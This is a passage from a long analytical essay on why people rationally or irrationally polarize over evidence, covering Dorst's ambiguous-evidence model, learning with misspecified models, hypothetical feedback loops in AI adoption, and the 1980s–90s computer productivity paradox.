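A regular reader of the AI debate could probably have guessed which commentators would accept METR's conclusion about Anthropic and which would look for another explanation. A disagreement can look this entrenched for several reasons. Two people may keep disagreeing however much evidence they share, for example because they are unsure what the signals mean. They may also move further apart after seeing the same evidence. People may even be able to predict which way their own beliefs will shift. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that standard Bayesian theory rules out such predictable shifts, but that they can be rational anyway.

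### Moving apart on the same evidence

In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups became more confident in what they already believed. Many psychologists took this as proof of bias. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two Bayesians could do the same, even if they agree on how likely each result is in every situation.

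In their example, Alice gives an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime, and Bob gives 20%. Each also thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts disagree with them. If the experts are right, a study finds the truth 90% of the time. If they are wrong, their bias reduces this to 50%. Conflicting studies therefore suggest that the experts are wrong, which Alice takes as evidence that the death penalty deters crime and Bob takes as evidence that it doesn't. Her probability rises to 88% and his falls to 12%.

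Such a split requires an extra source of uncertainty, which here is the experts' bias. When Jern and colleagues picked the probabilities at random for situations of this kind, the two people's beliefs moved apart in roughly 5–12% of trials.

The example explains how two people can move apart, but not why whole camps do. Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, discuss an experiment in which people read about a false alarm that briefly put the United States on heightened readiness for nuclear war. Supporters of nuclear deterrence became surer that it was safe, and opponents became surer that it wasn't. The story reassures people who think backup checks matter most, because officials caught the mistake, but it alarms people who think the warning system itself must work. Most participants already knew of the incident, so those who still supported deterrence may have been mainly people who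 trusted backup checks.

Benoît and Dubra imagine two people who disagree about why places adopt the death penalty. The first gives a 17% chance that places adopt it because murders are rising, and the second gives a 1% chance. If that is the reason, a later fall in murders suggests that the penalty works. If places adopt it for political reasons, murders would usually have fallen anyway, so a later rise suggests that it doesn't work. Both people start with a 50% belief that the penalty works. After they read a study in which murders rose in one place and fell in another, the first person is at 50.1% and the second is at 47.9%. A second study with the same result moves them to 53.0% and 46.2%.

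Benoît and Dubra prove that a group of people who already share the same evidence, such as experts on a subject, splits cleanly in this way exactly when the new evidence can count for or against the claim and resembles what they have seen before. Studies that find much more code but few additional software releases fit this description. Readers who care about code and readers who care about finished software have already drawn different conclusions from such results, so another similar result would probably push them further apart. Evidence of an unfamiliar kind would be less likely to do so. People in this model start from a common prior, and their beliefs still converge eventually.

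### Why a standard Bayesian can't see the shift coming

Alice's rise to 88% is predictable only to someone who knows that the two studies will conflict. Before reading them, she considers three results possible:

| What the two studies find | Chance, according to Alice | Her probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both find that the death penalty deters crime | 30% | 96% |
| They conflict | 40% | 88% |
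| Both find that it doesn't | 30% | 54% |

The average of her possible later probabilities, weighted by these chances, is 80%, which is where she started. This is the same averaging that Aumann's proof uses, and it holds for any claim q and any evidence E:

P(q) = P(E) · P(q|E) + P(not E) · P(q|not E)

The rule that today's probability must equal the expected later probability is called *Reflection* or the *martingale property*. If Alice expected the studies to leave her at 85% on average, she should already be at 85%.

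People's actual beliefs often break this rule. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. Most Oxford students accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, and most Harvard students rejected it. Cohen had no opinion, but he could predict which one he would acquire at each university. A graduate choosing between an AI company and a university today could similarly predict their future view on self-sustaining acceleration, though their choice of employer is no evidence about that acceleration. Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that most rational theories of polarization overlook this predictability.

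### When the right response is unclear

Dorst keeps most of the Bayesian framework. He still assumes that the facts about a person, including their evidence, determine one precise set of rational probabilities, but he drops the assumption that a rational person can always tell what those probabilities are. He calls evidence *ambiguous* when it leaves a person rationally unsure how confident they should be, even if they know exactly how confident they are.

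In Dorst's theory, ambiguity means that there is a single right probability and the person is unsure what it is. Economists usually use the word for cases where a person may be unable to settle on one probability, which they often represent with a range of probabilities. In the kind of example that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, the person considers the probability of drawing a red ball from an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Dorst's ambiguity also differs from doubt about a signal model, which left Gregor sure how to respond to every frequency he might observe.

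Dorst also needs a test of which changes in belief are rational, since otherwise he could excuse any bias as a response to ambiguity. He requires that evidence never have negative expected value, meaning that before seeing the evidence, a person must expect to make any decision at least as well after seeing it as they could now. This amounts to expecting their later beliefs to be at least as accurate as their present ones.

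He then proves two theorems. If evidence is never ambiguous, a change in belief passes the test exactly when it obeys the martingale rule, so nobody can rationally expect to shift in a particular direction. If evidence is ambiguous and some starting beliefs pass the test, then some starting beliefs both pass it and break the rule. So it is possible to rationally expect a shift if and only if evidence is ambiguous, but this doesn't mean that everyone who faces ambiguous evidence should expect one.

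### The word search

In Dorst's main example, an imaginary participant named Haley wants to know whether a fair coin landed heads. She has seven seconds to look at a string of letters and blanks. If the coin landed heads, the string fits an English word, as P?A?ET fits "planet", and she finds the word half the time. If it landed tails, no word fits.

| What happens | Chance | Standard probability of heads | Probability of heads in Dorst's model |
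|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she finds the word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Heads, but she misses the word | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Tails, so there is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12, or 58% |

A standard Bayesian learns only whether the search succeeded. Dorst thinks that a string with a hidden word may also look "word-like", and that Haley should respond to this hint even though she can't be sure she has noticed it. In this model, a credence of 2/3 that there is a word is right only when there is one, so if Haley knew that 2/3 was right, she could infer that there was a word. She can't infer this because she is unsure which credence is rational.

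Dorst's probabilities match the standard ones in two of the three cases and are closer to the truth in the third, when Haley misses a word. She therefore expects the search to make her more accurate, but also to raise her probability of heads from 50% to 58% on average. Thomas, who gets a solvable string only if the coin lands tails, expects his probability of heads to fall to 42% on average.

To test whether real people split like this, Dorst recruited 250 English speakers online and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant received evidence about four coin tosses. Among those who searched for words, people in Haley's position afterwards gave heads an average probability of 57.7%, and people in Thomas's position gave it 36.3%. That gap is 1.57 standard deviations if each person's answers are averaged first, and 0.70 if all the answers are pooled.

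The other participants drew marbles from urns. A marble was sometimes weak evidence about the coin, but it was never ambiguous, because anyone could calculate the right response. These participants also moved apart, but only to 54.6% and 48.1%. Weak evidence alone therefore doesn't explain the larger split.

The experiment is good evidence that such tasks predictably polarize people, but weaker evidence that their responses were rational. Participants who said they had found nothing put the probability of a word at 42% when there was one and 39% when there wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer, at 52% and 45%, when Dorst left out only people who were 100% sure of a word, but he hadn't planned that analysis. Participants shown an unsolvable string also stayed near 50% on average, although they should have dropped to 33% according to the model. Much of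 the polarization could come from people learning too little from an unsuccessful search.

### Two readers looking for flaws

Looking for flaws in a study is a similar search. A reader who finds a serious flaw has clear evidence against the study. If they find none, the study may be sound or they may have missed something, so it is hard to know how much more to trust it.

Suppose Alma and Gregor both give a 50% chance to the claim that AI greatly speeds up work at laboratories. They then see two studies, one for the claim and one against it, which seem to cancel out. Gregor examines the favourable study, perhaps a staff survey in which people may have overestimated their gains. The claim is 60% likely to be true if the study is sound and 40% likely if it is flawed. He thinks the study is as likely to be flawed as sound, and that if there is a flaw, he has a 50% chance of finding it.

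With the word-search probabilities, Gregor should end at 40% if he finds a flaw, 46.7% if he misses one and 53.3% if there is none, which averages to 48.3%. Alma examines the unfavourable study, perhaps a trial from which developers withheld the tasks best suited to AI. By the same reasoning, she should end at 51.7% on average. Both can therefore expect to disagree slightly after reading, even if each reads one study carefully and honestly.

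Dorst argues that it can be rational to examine only the study one dislikes. People are better at finding flaws in evidence against their own views, partly because they learned to answer objections to those views while becoming convinced of them. A search that is more likely to find a flaw also tends to have a larger expected gain in accuracy. Dorst simulated two groups of readers who started out 50% confident in a claim and always examined the study with the largest expected gain. Those better at finding flaws in studies against the claim ended at 60% on average, and those better at finding flaws in studies for it ended at 39%.

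Casual reading can have the same effect if good arguments are easier to recognise than bad ones. In another simulation, readers who saw only arguments for a claim ended at 65% on average, and those who saw only arguments against it ended at 33%. This could help explain why views at AI companies and universities diverge. People also can't take in all their evidence, so they attend to some questions and ignore others. Dorst (2024) argues in *Ideological Bayesians* that if what people see influences which questions they ask, their beliefs can shift predictably.

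### From an expected shift to a confident prediction

A single search raises Haley's probability of heads only from 50% to 58% on average, but she could confidently predict a large change if she did hundreds of searches about separate coins. Her average probability of heads would settle near 58%, so she would become almost certain that more than half of the coins had landed heads. She can foresee this at the start, when she thinks that claim is only about 50% likely.

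But this series of searches fails Dorst's own test. If Haley is 90% sure that she will end up at least 90% confident, and she trusts her later self, she should already be at least 81% confident. Dorst therefore relaxes the test so that she only has to expect better accuracy on the question she cares about, which here is how the searches and coins turned out. She may forget the letters she saw, and then she can no longer reconsider whether 1/3 or 2/3 was right, so she keeps her probability and finds the next search worthwhile. She approves of each search when she reaches it, although at the start she would have rejected the whole series.

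Someone who has read hundreds of AI studies has also forgotten most of the details, so the assumption is realistic. But it weakens the claim that the result is rational. Dorst conjectures that predictable polarization would disappear if people also had to expect to become more accurate about what their rational opinions are.

### A dealer who bets against Haley

If Haley expects her belief to rise, a dealer can apparently profit by trading with her. She now considers 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. She expects that after the search she will value a ticket that pays $1 if it landed tails at 42 cents on average. A dealer who buys the heads ticket from her now and the tails ticket later would pay about 92 cents on average for a guaranteed dollar.

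Dorst's defence is a proof that no dealer can guarantee a profit by offering Haley one fixed set of bets before a search and another fixed set after it. Suppose the dealer offers 42 cents for the tails ticket after the search. Haley sells only if she thinks the probability of tails is below 42%, which in the model happens only when the coin landed heads, so she keeps the 42 cents and pays nothing. She also won't agree before the search to sell at 42 cents, because she then thinks the ticket is worth 50.

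The proof doesn't cover a dealer whose price follows Haley's beliefs. Suppose Haley always sells the dealer the tails ticket at whatever price she then considers fair. If there is no word, she receives 67 cents and pays out $1. If she misses a word, she keeps 33 cents, and if she finds one, the ticket is worthless to both of them. She loses about 8 cents per toss on average, while a standard Bayesian breaks even. She may win on any single toss but is almost certain to lose over many. The betting objection therefore has some force, since Haley can foresee that her later prices will be too low on average.

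### Is this the right standard of rationality?

A stricter Bayesian would treat Haley's hint as ordinary evidence. Haley could estimate in advance how often a string will look word-like to her when there is a word and when there isn't, and then update on that impression. The martingale rule would hold again, and any predictable shift would be a mistake. Dorst answers that this assumes people can always be certain what they have learned. He argues that the usual justifications of Bayesian updating, such as greater accuracy and better decisions, don't require that assumption.

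In an online reply, Dorst says it is standard to define rationality as "doing the best you CAN". Whether Haley meets that definition depends on what she can do. Dorst assumes that she can only keep her old beliefs, switch to fixed new ones or respond as the model describes. If she could also subtract 11 percentage points from her confidence whenever she found no word, her average confidence would return to 50%. Before the search, she would expect this correction to make her more accurate, measured by squared error. After the search, she would see no reason to apply it. Someone who thinks a rational person should stick to such a correction will reject Dorst's conclusion, even if they accept that evidence can be ambiguous.

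### Pooling what each reader found

If Haley and Thomas were standard Bayesians, telling each other which words they found would bring both back to 50% on average. In Dorst's model, it narrows the gap between their averages only from about 17 percentage points to 15. They then agree about every coin for which either found a word, but for the remaining coins Haley's average is 65% and Thomas's is 35%.

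Exchanging exact probabilities would close the rest of the gap if it were common knowledge that both observers had been rational, the condition Lederman stresses. Dorst answers that they don't know this about each other.

Still, the exchange gives them a reason to doubt themselves. After many searches, Haley thinks 58% of the coins landed heads, so she should expect Thomas to have found about 21 words per 100 tosses. But they have each found about 25, which is what an even split of heads and tails would produce. In Dorst's model she can't learn from this mismatch because she treats every coin separately, but a real person could.

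Alma and Gregor could make the same check by pooling the flaws they found. If they are equally skilled and have found about as many flaws in the favourable studies as in the unfavourable ones, neither should assume the other side's studies are worse. They could also swap studies and search again. Dorst cites experiments in which telling people to be unbiased didn't stop their views from diverging, but getting them to examine both sides equally did.

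## Learning with a wrong model, and beliefs that confirm themselves

Even if Alma and Gregor examined every study fairly, they could both be wrong, because neither may have considered the true explanation. A person whose hypotheses all exclude the true process has a *misspecified model*. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that as data accumulate, such a person's beliefs end up confined to whichever of their hypotheses are closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, confirm this for a wide range of models.

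### The closest wrong answer

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how strongly a typical observation counts against a hypothesis when compared with the truth. If p(y) is the true probability of an observation y, and q(y) is its probability under the hypothesis, then

divergence = average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over the observations that the true process produces

It is zero only if the hypothesis gives every observation its true probability. The forecasting study used the same formula to measure how far a crux would move someone's forecast.

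Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but a learner considers only 50% and 90% possible. Both hypotheses are off by 20 percentage points, but their divergences from the true distribution are 0.082 and 0.154, using natural logarithms. The 90% hypothesis does worse because it gives tails a 10% chance, while the coin lands tails 30% of the time. Each toss adds 0.071 on average to the learner's log odds for 50%, so after 100 tosses the odds have typically shifted towards 50% by a factor of about 1,260. As tosses accumulate, the learner becomes certain of 50%.

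Beliefs may never settle if two hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose the coin is fair and the learner considers only 40% and 60%. Each head multiplies the odds for 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by about 25 on average, which is enough to make the learner more than 99.99% sure of one hypothesis. Later tosses will eventually make them just as sure of the other, and they will keep switching between the two forever.

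### One jump and two wrong trends

Suppose that a capabilities index rises by 15 points a year for four years, plus a single jump of 10 points at the end of the third year. Gregor considers only straight lines, while Alma considers only curves whose pace rises by the same amount each year. New benchmarks keep adding measurements spread evenly over these four years, each with a random, normally distributed error of about 3 points. With errors like these, each observer eventually settles on whichever of their curves has the smallest average squared distance from the true path.

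Gregor concludes that the index has always risen by 17.8 points a year, while Alma concludes that it has sped up from 10.8 points a year to 24.8. The table shows where each expects the index to go if it started at zero.

| End of year | True index | Gregor's line | Alma's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 68 | 73 |
| 6 | 100 | 104 | 130 |
| 8 | 130 | 139 | 200 |

More measurements of the same years make both of them more confident in their wrong conclusions. After 400 measurements, Gregor is 95% sure that the pace is between about 17.6 and 18.1 points a year. Before seeing the data, he would have expected that many measurements to reveal the true trend, but the theorems behind that expectation apply only when the truth is among his hypotheses.

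Someone who compared only these two curves would strongly favour Alma's. It typically misses the true path by 2.0 points and Gregor's by 2.9, which gives a Bayes factor of about 200,000 after 50 measurements. But a steepening curve can fit a recent jump better than a straight line can, so its better fit is weak evidence that progress is accelerating. This matters for Anthropic's index, where some readers suspect a jump.

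More years of data would correct most of Alma's error. If the index kept rising by 15 points a year until the end of year six, the jump would fall in the middle of the record, and her best curve would be almost straight. She and Gregor would both put the pace at about 17.5 points a year, and further years would bring them closer to 15. But if Alma insisted that the pace must rise by at least 2 points a year every year, she would go on forecasting acceleration no matter how long the record became.

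### When beliefs change the data

The index in this example doesn't depend on what Alma and Gregor believe. In many other cases, people's beliefs determine what they try and therefore what they observe. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, which Levine and Fudenberg (1993) describe in their paper of that name, everyone acts in the best way given their beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything that people then see. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently.

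For example, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) considers investors who can buy risky assets or a safe one. Extremely pessimistic investors stay with the safe asset, and because its return is already known, they never get evidence against their pessimism. Investors who are extremely optimistic buy the risky assets and gradually learn how good the market really is.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend self-confirming equilibrium to people whose beliefs don't predict the data perfectly. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, people act optimally given their beliefs, and their beliefs are the ones that, among those they consider possible, best fit the data their own actions produce. Self-confirming equilibrium is the special case in which the beliefs fit those data exactly.

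In one of their examples, an instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones. The feedback has no effect and each performance is independent of the last, so a student usually does better after a bad performance and worse after a good one. If the instructor criticises every below-average performance, the next one is better by 0.8 standard deviations on average. An instructor who doesn't consider chance concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and so starts criticising some good performances too.

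Starting beliefs can also determine what people end up believing and doing. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2022) shows that every particularly stable Berk–Nash equilibrium is a very likely outcome for some initial beliefs. If a situation has two such equilibria, two firms with the same tools and the same way of learning could settle into different habits, and each firm could have years of its own data supporting its habits.

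### The overconfident learner

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies a person who overrates their own ability and never revises that opinion. The person blames disappointing results on something else, and acting on this mistake makes the results worse.

Numbers make their main example easier to follow. A manager's output is her ability plus her staff's ability, minus half a point for every point her level of control differs from what suits her staff. Both abilities are actually 0, but she is certain that hers is 6. At first she judges her staff correctly and gives them the right amount of freedom.

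She expects an output of 6 and gets 0. To explain this, she lowers her estimate of her staff's ability to −4. She now thinks that their low ability reduced output by 4 points and that giving them too much freedom reduced it by another 2. So she tightens control to suit staff of that ability, which lowers the real output to −2. She had expected 2, so she lowers her estimate again, to about −6.7. The process ends with her estimate at −12 and output at −6. Her prediction, 6 − 12 = −6, now matches output exactly, so she sees no reason to doubt herself. If she had been unable to change her level of control, her estimate would have stayed at −4 and output at 0.

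If each point of wrong control lowers output by 0.8 points instead of 0.5, the manager's estimate falls further, to −30, and output falls to −24. Underconfidence does much less damage. At the original 0.5, a manager who underrates herself by 6 points ends up overrating her staff by 4 and losing 2 points of output. Good results make her too optimistic about her staff, but she then gives them too much freedom, which lowers output and corrects part of her error.

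Misguided learning depends on a false belief that the person never questions. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that overconfident participants in an experiment formed increasingly mistaken beliefs in this way. Letting them experiment and gather new information didn't help, and sometimes made things worse.

### Three loops in AI

None of these papers is about AI acceleration. The three cases below are hypothetical applications of their ideas. They show how false beliefs about AI could survive, but not how often they do.

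Suppose a firm believes that AI saves 10% of the time on short tasks and none on long ones. It is right about short tasks, but AI actually saves 40% on long ones. The firm gives AI only short tasks, and every month its records show the 10% saving it expected. It never collects the data that would contradict its belief about long tasks. A firm that overrated AI on long tasks would try it on them and could discover its mistake, as Ba's optimistic investors do.

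The firm's opinion of AI may also get worse over time. If the firm overrates how well it organises its projects, it may blame AI for disappointing results and give it even less to do. The firm may still correct its opinion, because competitors may report better results, employees may try long tasks on their own, and every new model is a reason to test again. This loop is therefore most likely to last where firms keep their results secret.

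Suppose a laboratory has a quarter of its staff and chips working on AI research. Expecting AI to speed up this research, it raises the share to half, which doubles the research effort. With λ at 0.6, progress becomes 1.5 times as fast even if AI contributes nothing. If the laboratory credits AI with the whole increase, it has a reason to move the other half too. If it does, progress rises to 2.3 times its original pace. The trend now looks like self-sustaining acceleration, although the added staff and chips produced all of it.

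This loop can't continue indefinitely, because the laboratory eventually runs out of staff and computing power to move into the research. If research keeps getting harder, progress then slows, which contradicts the belief that AI is accelerating it. But the correction may take years if the apparent success attracts investors whose money buys more chips. Anyone who can see how much staff and computing power went into the research can detect the mistake sooner, as METR could at Anthropic.

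Suppose a government thinks there is a 1% chance of dangerously fast AI progress in the next few years. Measuring progress inside laboratories would cost $20 million, and an early warning would be worth $1 billion if the acceleration were real. The expected benefit is only $10 million, so the government doesn't pay for the measurements. It then sees no sign of acceleration, but it would see none whether or not acceleration was happening, so the absence of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the government's estimate at 1%. If officials take it as reassurance, they make a further mistake.

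Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, discuss similar false beliefs, which they call "superstitions", about economic policies that nobody has tried. A government that starts at 3% would buy the measurements and could discover that it had been too worried. So small differences in starting beliefs can determine whether a government learns anything.

The firm and the government can go on mistakenly doubting AI for a long time, while the laboratory's mistaken confidence eventually reaches a limit. This doesn't show that false doubt is more common than false confidence. Laboratories have better data than most firms and governments, but stronger financial reasons to misread it.

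### Finding out that a model doesn't fit

Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses a person already has, so it cannot show that all of them are bad. That takes a separate check, and one way to do it is to generate imaginary data from the fitted model and see whether the real data look similar. In the example of the index, readings are about 5 points below both observers' curves just before the jump and about 5 points above them just after. With 25 readings on each side of the jump, chance would normally move each side's average by only 0.6 points. Alma and Gregor could both see that something was wrong at the end of year three, even if neither had yet thought of a jump.

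This check wouldn't help the firm that gives AI only short tasks, because its model fits all of its data. It wouldn't help the overconfident manager either. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, even with endless data, her errors in predicting output look just like the random noise she expects. To discover their mistake, people in this position have to do something they believe is unwise, such as giving AI a few long tasks chosen at random.

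People may also overlook evidence that they already have. In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (2023), Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein describe a patient who thinks that colds rarely end quickly without medicine. She tracks how fast she recovers with medicine but not without it, because she thinks she already knows how long that takes, so she never notices that the medicine does nothing. A programmer who times only the tasks done with AI could make the same mistake. The developers in METR's first trial did misjudge whether AI was saving them time.

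Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues find that people are more likely to notice such errors when they are unsure enough to collect the relevant data for some other reason. A newcomer who doesn't know how long tasks take without AI would have to time tasks both with and without it, and could discover what the experienced programmer missed. This is one reason outside reviewers can be useful even if they know less than the staff.

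### When people abandon a bad model

Checking a model is more useful if people have another model to switch to. A later version of Ba's paper, *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies a person who uses one model at a time and switches when the Bayes factor in favor of a rival exceeds a fixed threshold. If the rival is correct and the current model can't match the data in the long run, the person eventually drops the current model, however high the threshold.

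But a person can keep a wrong model forever, even when comparing it with the correct one. Ba's example is an artist whose average sales equal his effort plus his talent, multiplied by demand. His talent is really 1 and demand is 2. If he thinks his talent is 2, he concludes from poor sales that demand is only 1, and he stops making any effort. His model then predicts average sales of (0 + 2) × 1 = 2, which matches the true average of (0 + 1) × 2 = 2. The correct model would predict his sales no better, so he has no reason to switch to it.

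If he thinks his talent is 0, he works harder than he should. Demand looks like 4 when he puts in one unit of effort and 3 when he puts in two, so no single level of demand can explain his results. He alternates between the two effort levels and eventually realises that he has underrated himself.

The person also has to keep the wrong model through the early data. Ba shows that a wrong model can persist against any rival only if the person initially gives enough probability to the parameter values that will later fit. With a switching threshold of 20, that probability must be more than 1/20, or 5%. A stubborn person has a higher threshold, so they can keep a wrong model with less initial confidence in those values.

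Switching models too readily is also dangerous. Suppose that twelve outcomes are equally likely and a person correctly believes this, but also considers twelve rival models, each of which assigns nearly all its probability to a different outcome. Whatever happens, one rival will have given it about eleven or twelve times the probability that the correct model did. A person who switches when this ratio exceeds 10 will do so after a single observation. In a case that Ba constructs, the new model then leads the person to act in a way that produces no further evidence against it, so they never switch back. The remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more rivals. Observers of AI face this problem whenever people offer a dozen explanations for a surprising benchmark score and one of them fits perfectly.

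Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, study populations in which models become more common if they lead to better decisions. A model that explains the data better can disappear if it leads people to act worse. In AI, a forecaster with a more accurate view of past progress might lose influence to one whose cruder view happened to lead to better investments.

### Is it rational never to check?

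A person who never checks their model can still be rational in the sense that they update their beliefs coherently. If Gregor is certain that progress follows a straight line, he will attribute any strange pattern to chance. No check could change his forecast, so given his beliefs, checking is a waste of time.

This is much harder to call reasonable. Gregor knows that simple models of technology have often failed, so he has no good reason to be certain that one of his straight lines is right. If he admits even a 1% chance that they are all wrong, an afternoon's check is easily worth doing before an important decision. He can't get the same protection just by adding "something else" to his list of hypotheses, because to use Bayes' rule he would also have to say how probable each observation would be if "something else" were true.

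Several theorists have concluded that Bayes' rule was never meant to be the only guide for learning with a wrong model. Leonard Savage, whom Ba quotes, thought his theory suited only "modest little worlds" in which a person can list the possibilities. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, cites the argument that when evidence can't single out a prior, admitting this may be more rational than choosing one for the sake of coherence. Bervoets, Faure and Renou identify a way a learner in Berk's situation may benefit from departing from Bayes' rule.

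Doubting one's model does not fully solve this problem. Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* describes a decision-maker who fears that none of their models is true and hedges against this, but who worries less when one of those models explains past observations well. The firm that gives AI only short tasks would soon stop worrying, because it never assigns the tasks whose results might surprise it.

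Reasonable people can also stop experimenting too early. Suppose the firm tries AI on five long tasks, is unlucky with all of them, and decides that more trials would cost too much. It may then be wrong about AI for years without making a mistake in reasoning. A firm that has never tried AI on a long task can't excuse its error this way.

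## The computer productivity paradox

American companies faced a similar uncertainty about computers in the 1980s. They had spent heavily, the returns looked poor, and nobody could say whether they should wait, reorganise or stop buying. Robert Solow gave the puzzle its best-known form in the *New York Times Book Review* of 12 July 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists argued about the puzzle for more than a decade, using the same public statistics.

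Growth in US output per hour fell from 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.2% between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Output per hour doubles in 21 years at the first rate and in 58 years at the second. *Total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs, including machines, grew by 0.3% a year between 1979 and 1994, down from 2.2%.

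### How small computers were

*The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993) showed that these figures had little to do with computers. The country's stock of information technology was worth about 10% of a year's output. If it earned a 20% return, it would have raised output by 2%. Companies had built up that stock over about 30 years, so it would have added less than 0.07 percentage points to growth each year.

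Suppose that other influences, such as oil prices, typically move a decade's average growth by half a percentage point, and that growth is a full point lower than expected. That shortfall is only about 1.3 times as likely if computers are useless as it is if they return 20%. The slump was therefore almost no evidence about computers, although many people treated it as the main evidence. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) lists the same point first among the common explanations, which is that computers weren't "everywhere" in economic terms.

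The economist Stephen Roach reported that output per production worker rose by 16.9% between the mid-1970s and 1986, while output per information worker fell by 6.6%. But Brynjolfsson points out that software for planning deliveries might let a firm replace two truckers with one clerk. If the firm had ten truckers and two clerks, its output per clerk would fall by a third, even though it would make the same deliveries with 11 people instead of 12.

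### Four explanations and what they predicted

Studies of individual firms were also disappointing. One found that computers added roughly nothing to the output of 60 business units, and another found that each dollar spent on computers returned about 80 cents. Brynjolfsson grouped the possible explanations into four categories, which led to different expectations about later data.

| Explanation | What was going wrong | Later data it predicted |
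|---|---|---|
| Mismeasurement | Statistics miss gains in quality, variety and convenience | Better measures would raise past growth, while official figures could stay low indefinitely |
| Lags | People and firms need years to learn to use computers | Official productivity would rise later, by enough to repay the early costs |
| Redistribution | Firms use computers to take business from each other | Heavy investors would beat their rivals, but total productivity wouldn't rise |
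| Mismanagement | Managers overspend, or add computers to outdated procedures | Heavy investors would do no better until they reorganised |

Brynjolfsson thought mismeasurement might explain most of the gap. For example, cash machines could lower a bank's measured productivity if its output was counted in cheques, because customers wrote fewer of them. Martin Baily and Robert Gordon had found that corrections to the official methods would add 2.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth in finance, insurance and real estate between 1973 and 1987. However, measurement errors can't explain a slowdown if they were just as large before computers arrived. Critics also doubted that quality was improving, since much service seemed to be getting worse.

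The evidence for lags was thin in 1993. Brynjolfsson's own research had found that computers had their strongest effects on how firms were organised after two to three years, a delay too short to explain two disappointing decades. But he also calculated that the stock of computers was growing so fast that, if computers were productive, economists should start to notice the effect on national output "in the near future".

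### The electric motor

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David had proposed a much longer lag by comparing computers with electric motors. A steam-powered factory drove its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Many early users of electricity just replaced the engine with a large motor. The big gains came when owners put a motor on each machine and designed new factories around the order of the work. The San Francisco Fed (2026), a branch of the US central bank, dates commercial electric lighting to 1879 and the transformation of factories to the 1920s.

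David later restated his argument in *Understanding the Digital Economy's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, saying that several of the explanations apply at once. During a long transition, firms are still learning, and statisticians haven't yet found ways to count what is new. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since it fits almost any record except permanent stagnation.

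The comparison with electricity also gives different dates depending on the starting point. Electricity took about 40 years to transform factories. The same lag leads to the early 1990s, shortly before American productivity growth revived, if counted from the first commercial computers of the early 1950s, but to the early 2010s, when growth was weak, if counted from the first microprocessor in 1971. In the San Francisco Fed's timeline for AI, data-driven machine learning emerged in the 1990s and ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so a 40-year lag could put AI's big gains in the 2030s or the 2060s.

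### The revival and its causes

Output per hour in American business grew by 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004, and total factor productivity grew by 2% (Li, 2026, *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*). Economists took some time to recognise the change. In July 1998, *The Productivity Payoff of Computers* (Bakos, 1998) still described several as puzzled by the modest growth in official figures.

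To find the cause, they used *growth accounting*, which divides growth in output per hour into three parts:

growth in output per hour = contribution of capital per hour + contribution of workers' skills + growth in TFP

The contribution of a type of capital to labor productivity growth is its share of national income multiplied by the growth rate of that capital per hour worked. If computers earn 4% of national income and computer capital per hour grows by 25% a year, computers contribute one percentage point a year. Computers can also raise TFP if manufacturers get better at making them, or if the firms that use them find better ways to work.

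Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had used this method in 1994 and found that computers contributed little. In 2000 they found that the use and production of information technology explained about two-thirds of the roughly one-percentage-point rise in productivity growth between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh also found a rise of about a point. They attributed roughly 0.5 points to capital and 0.6 to TFP, with a small offset because workers' skills were improving more slowly. They saw little sign that TFP gains were spreading from computer makers to computer users.

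Growth accounting assumes that capital earns what it costs, so if a firm wastes money on computers, the method still counts the spending as a contribution to growth and records lower TFP growth. The estimates therefore couldn't prove that the spending had been worthwhile, but the rise in TFP made large-scale waste less likely.

Gordon accepted the national figures but disputed their meaning. In 2000 he argued that part of the revival was an ordinary effect of an economic boom. After he removed that part, the remaining gains were all in durable goods manufacturing, which included computers and made up about 12% of the economy.

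Technology investment collapsed in the 2001 recession, yet productivity kept growing quickly until 2004, with strong gains in retail and wholesale trade. This was good evidence against the boom as the explanation. But growth in output per hour then fell to an average of 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2022, and TFP growth fell to 0.5%, so people could again ask what computers had achieved.

### The productivity J-curve

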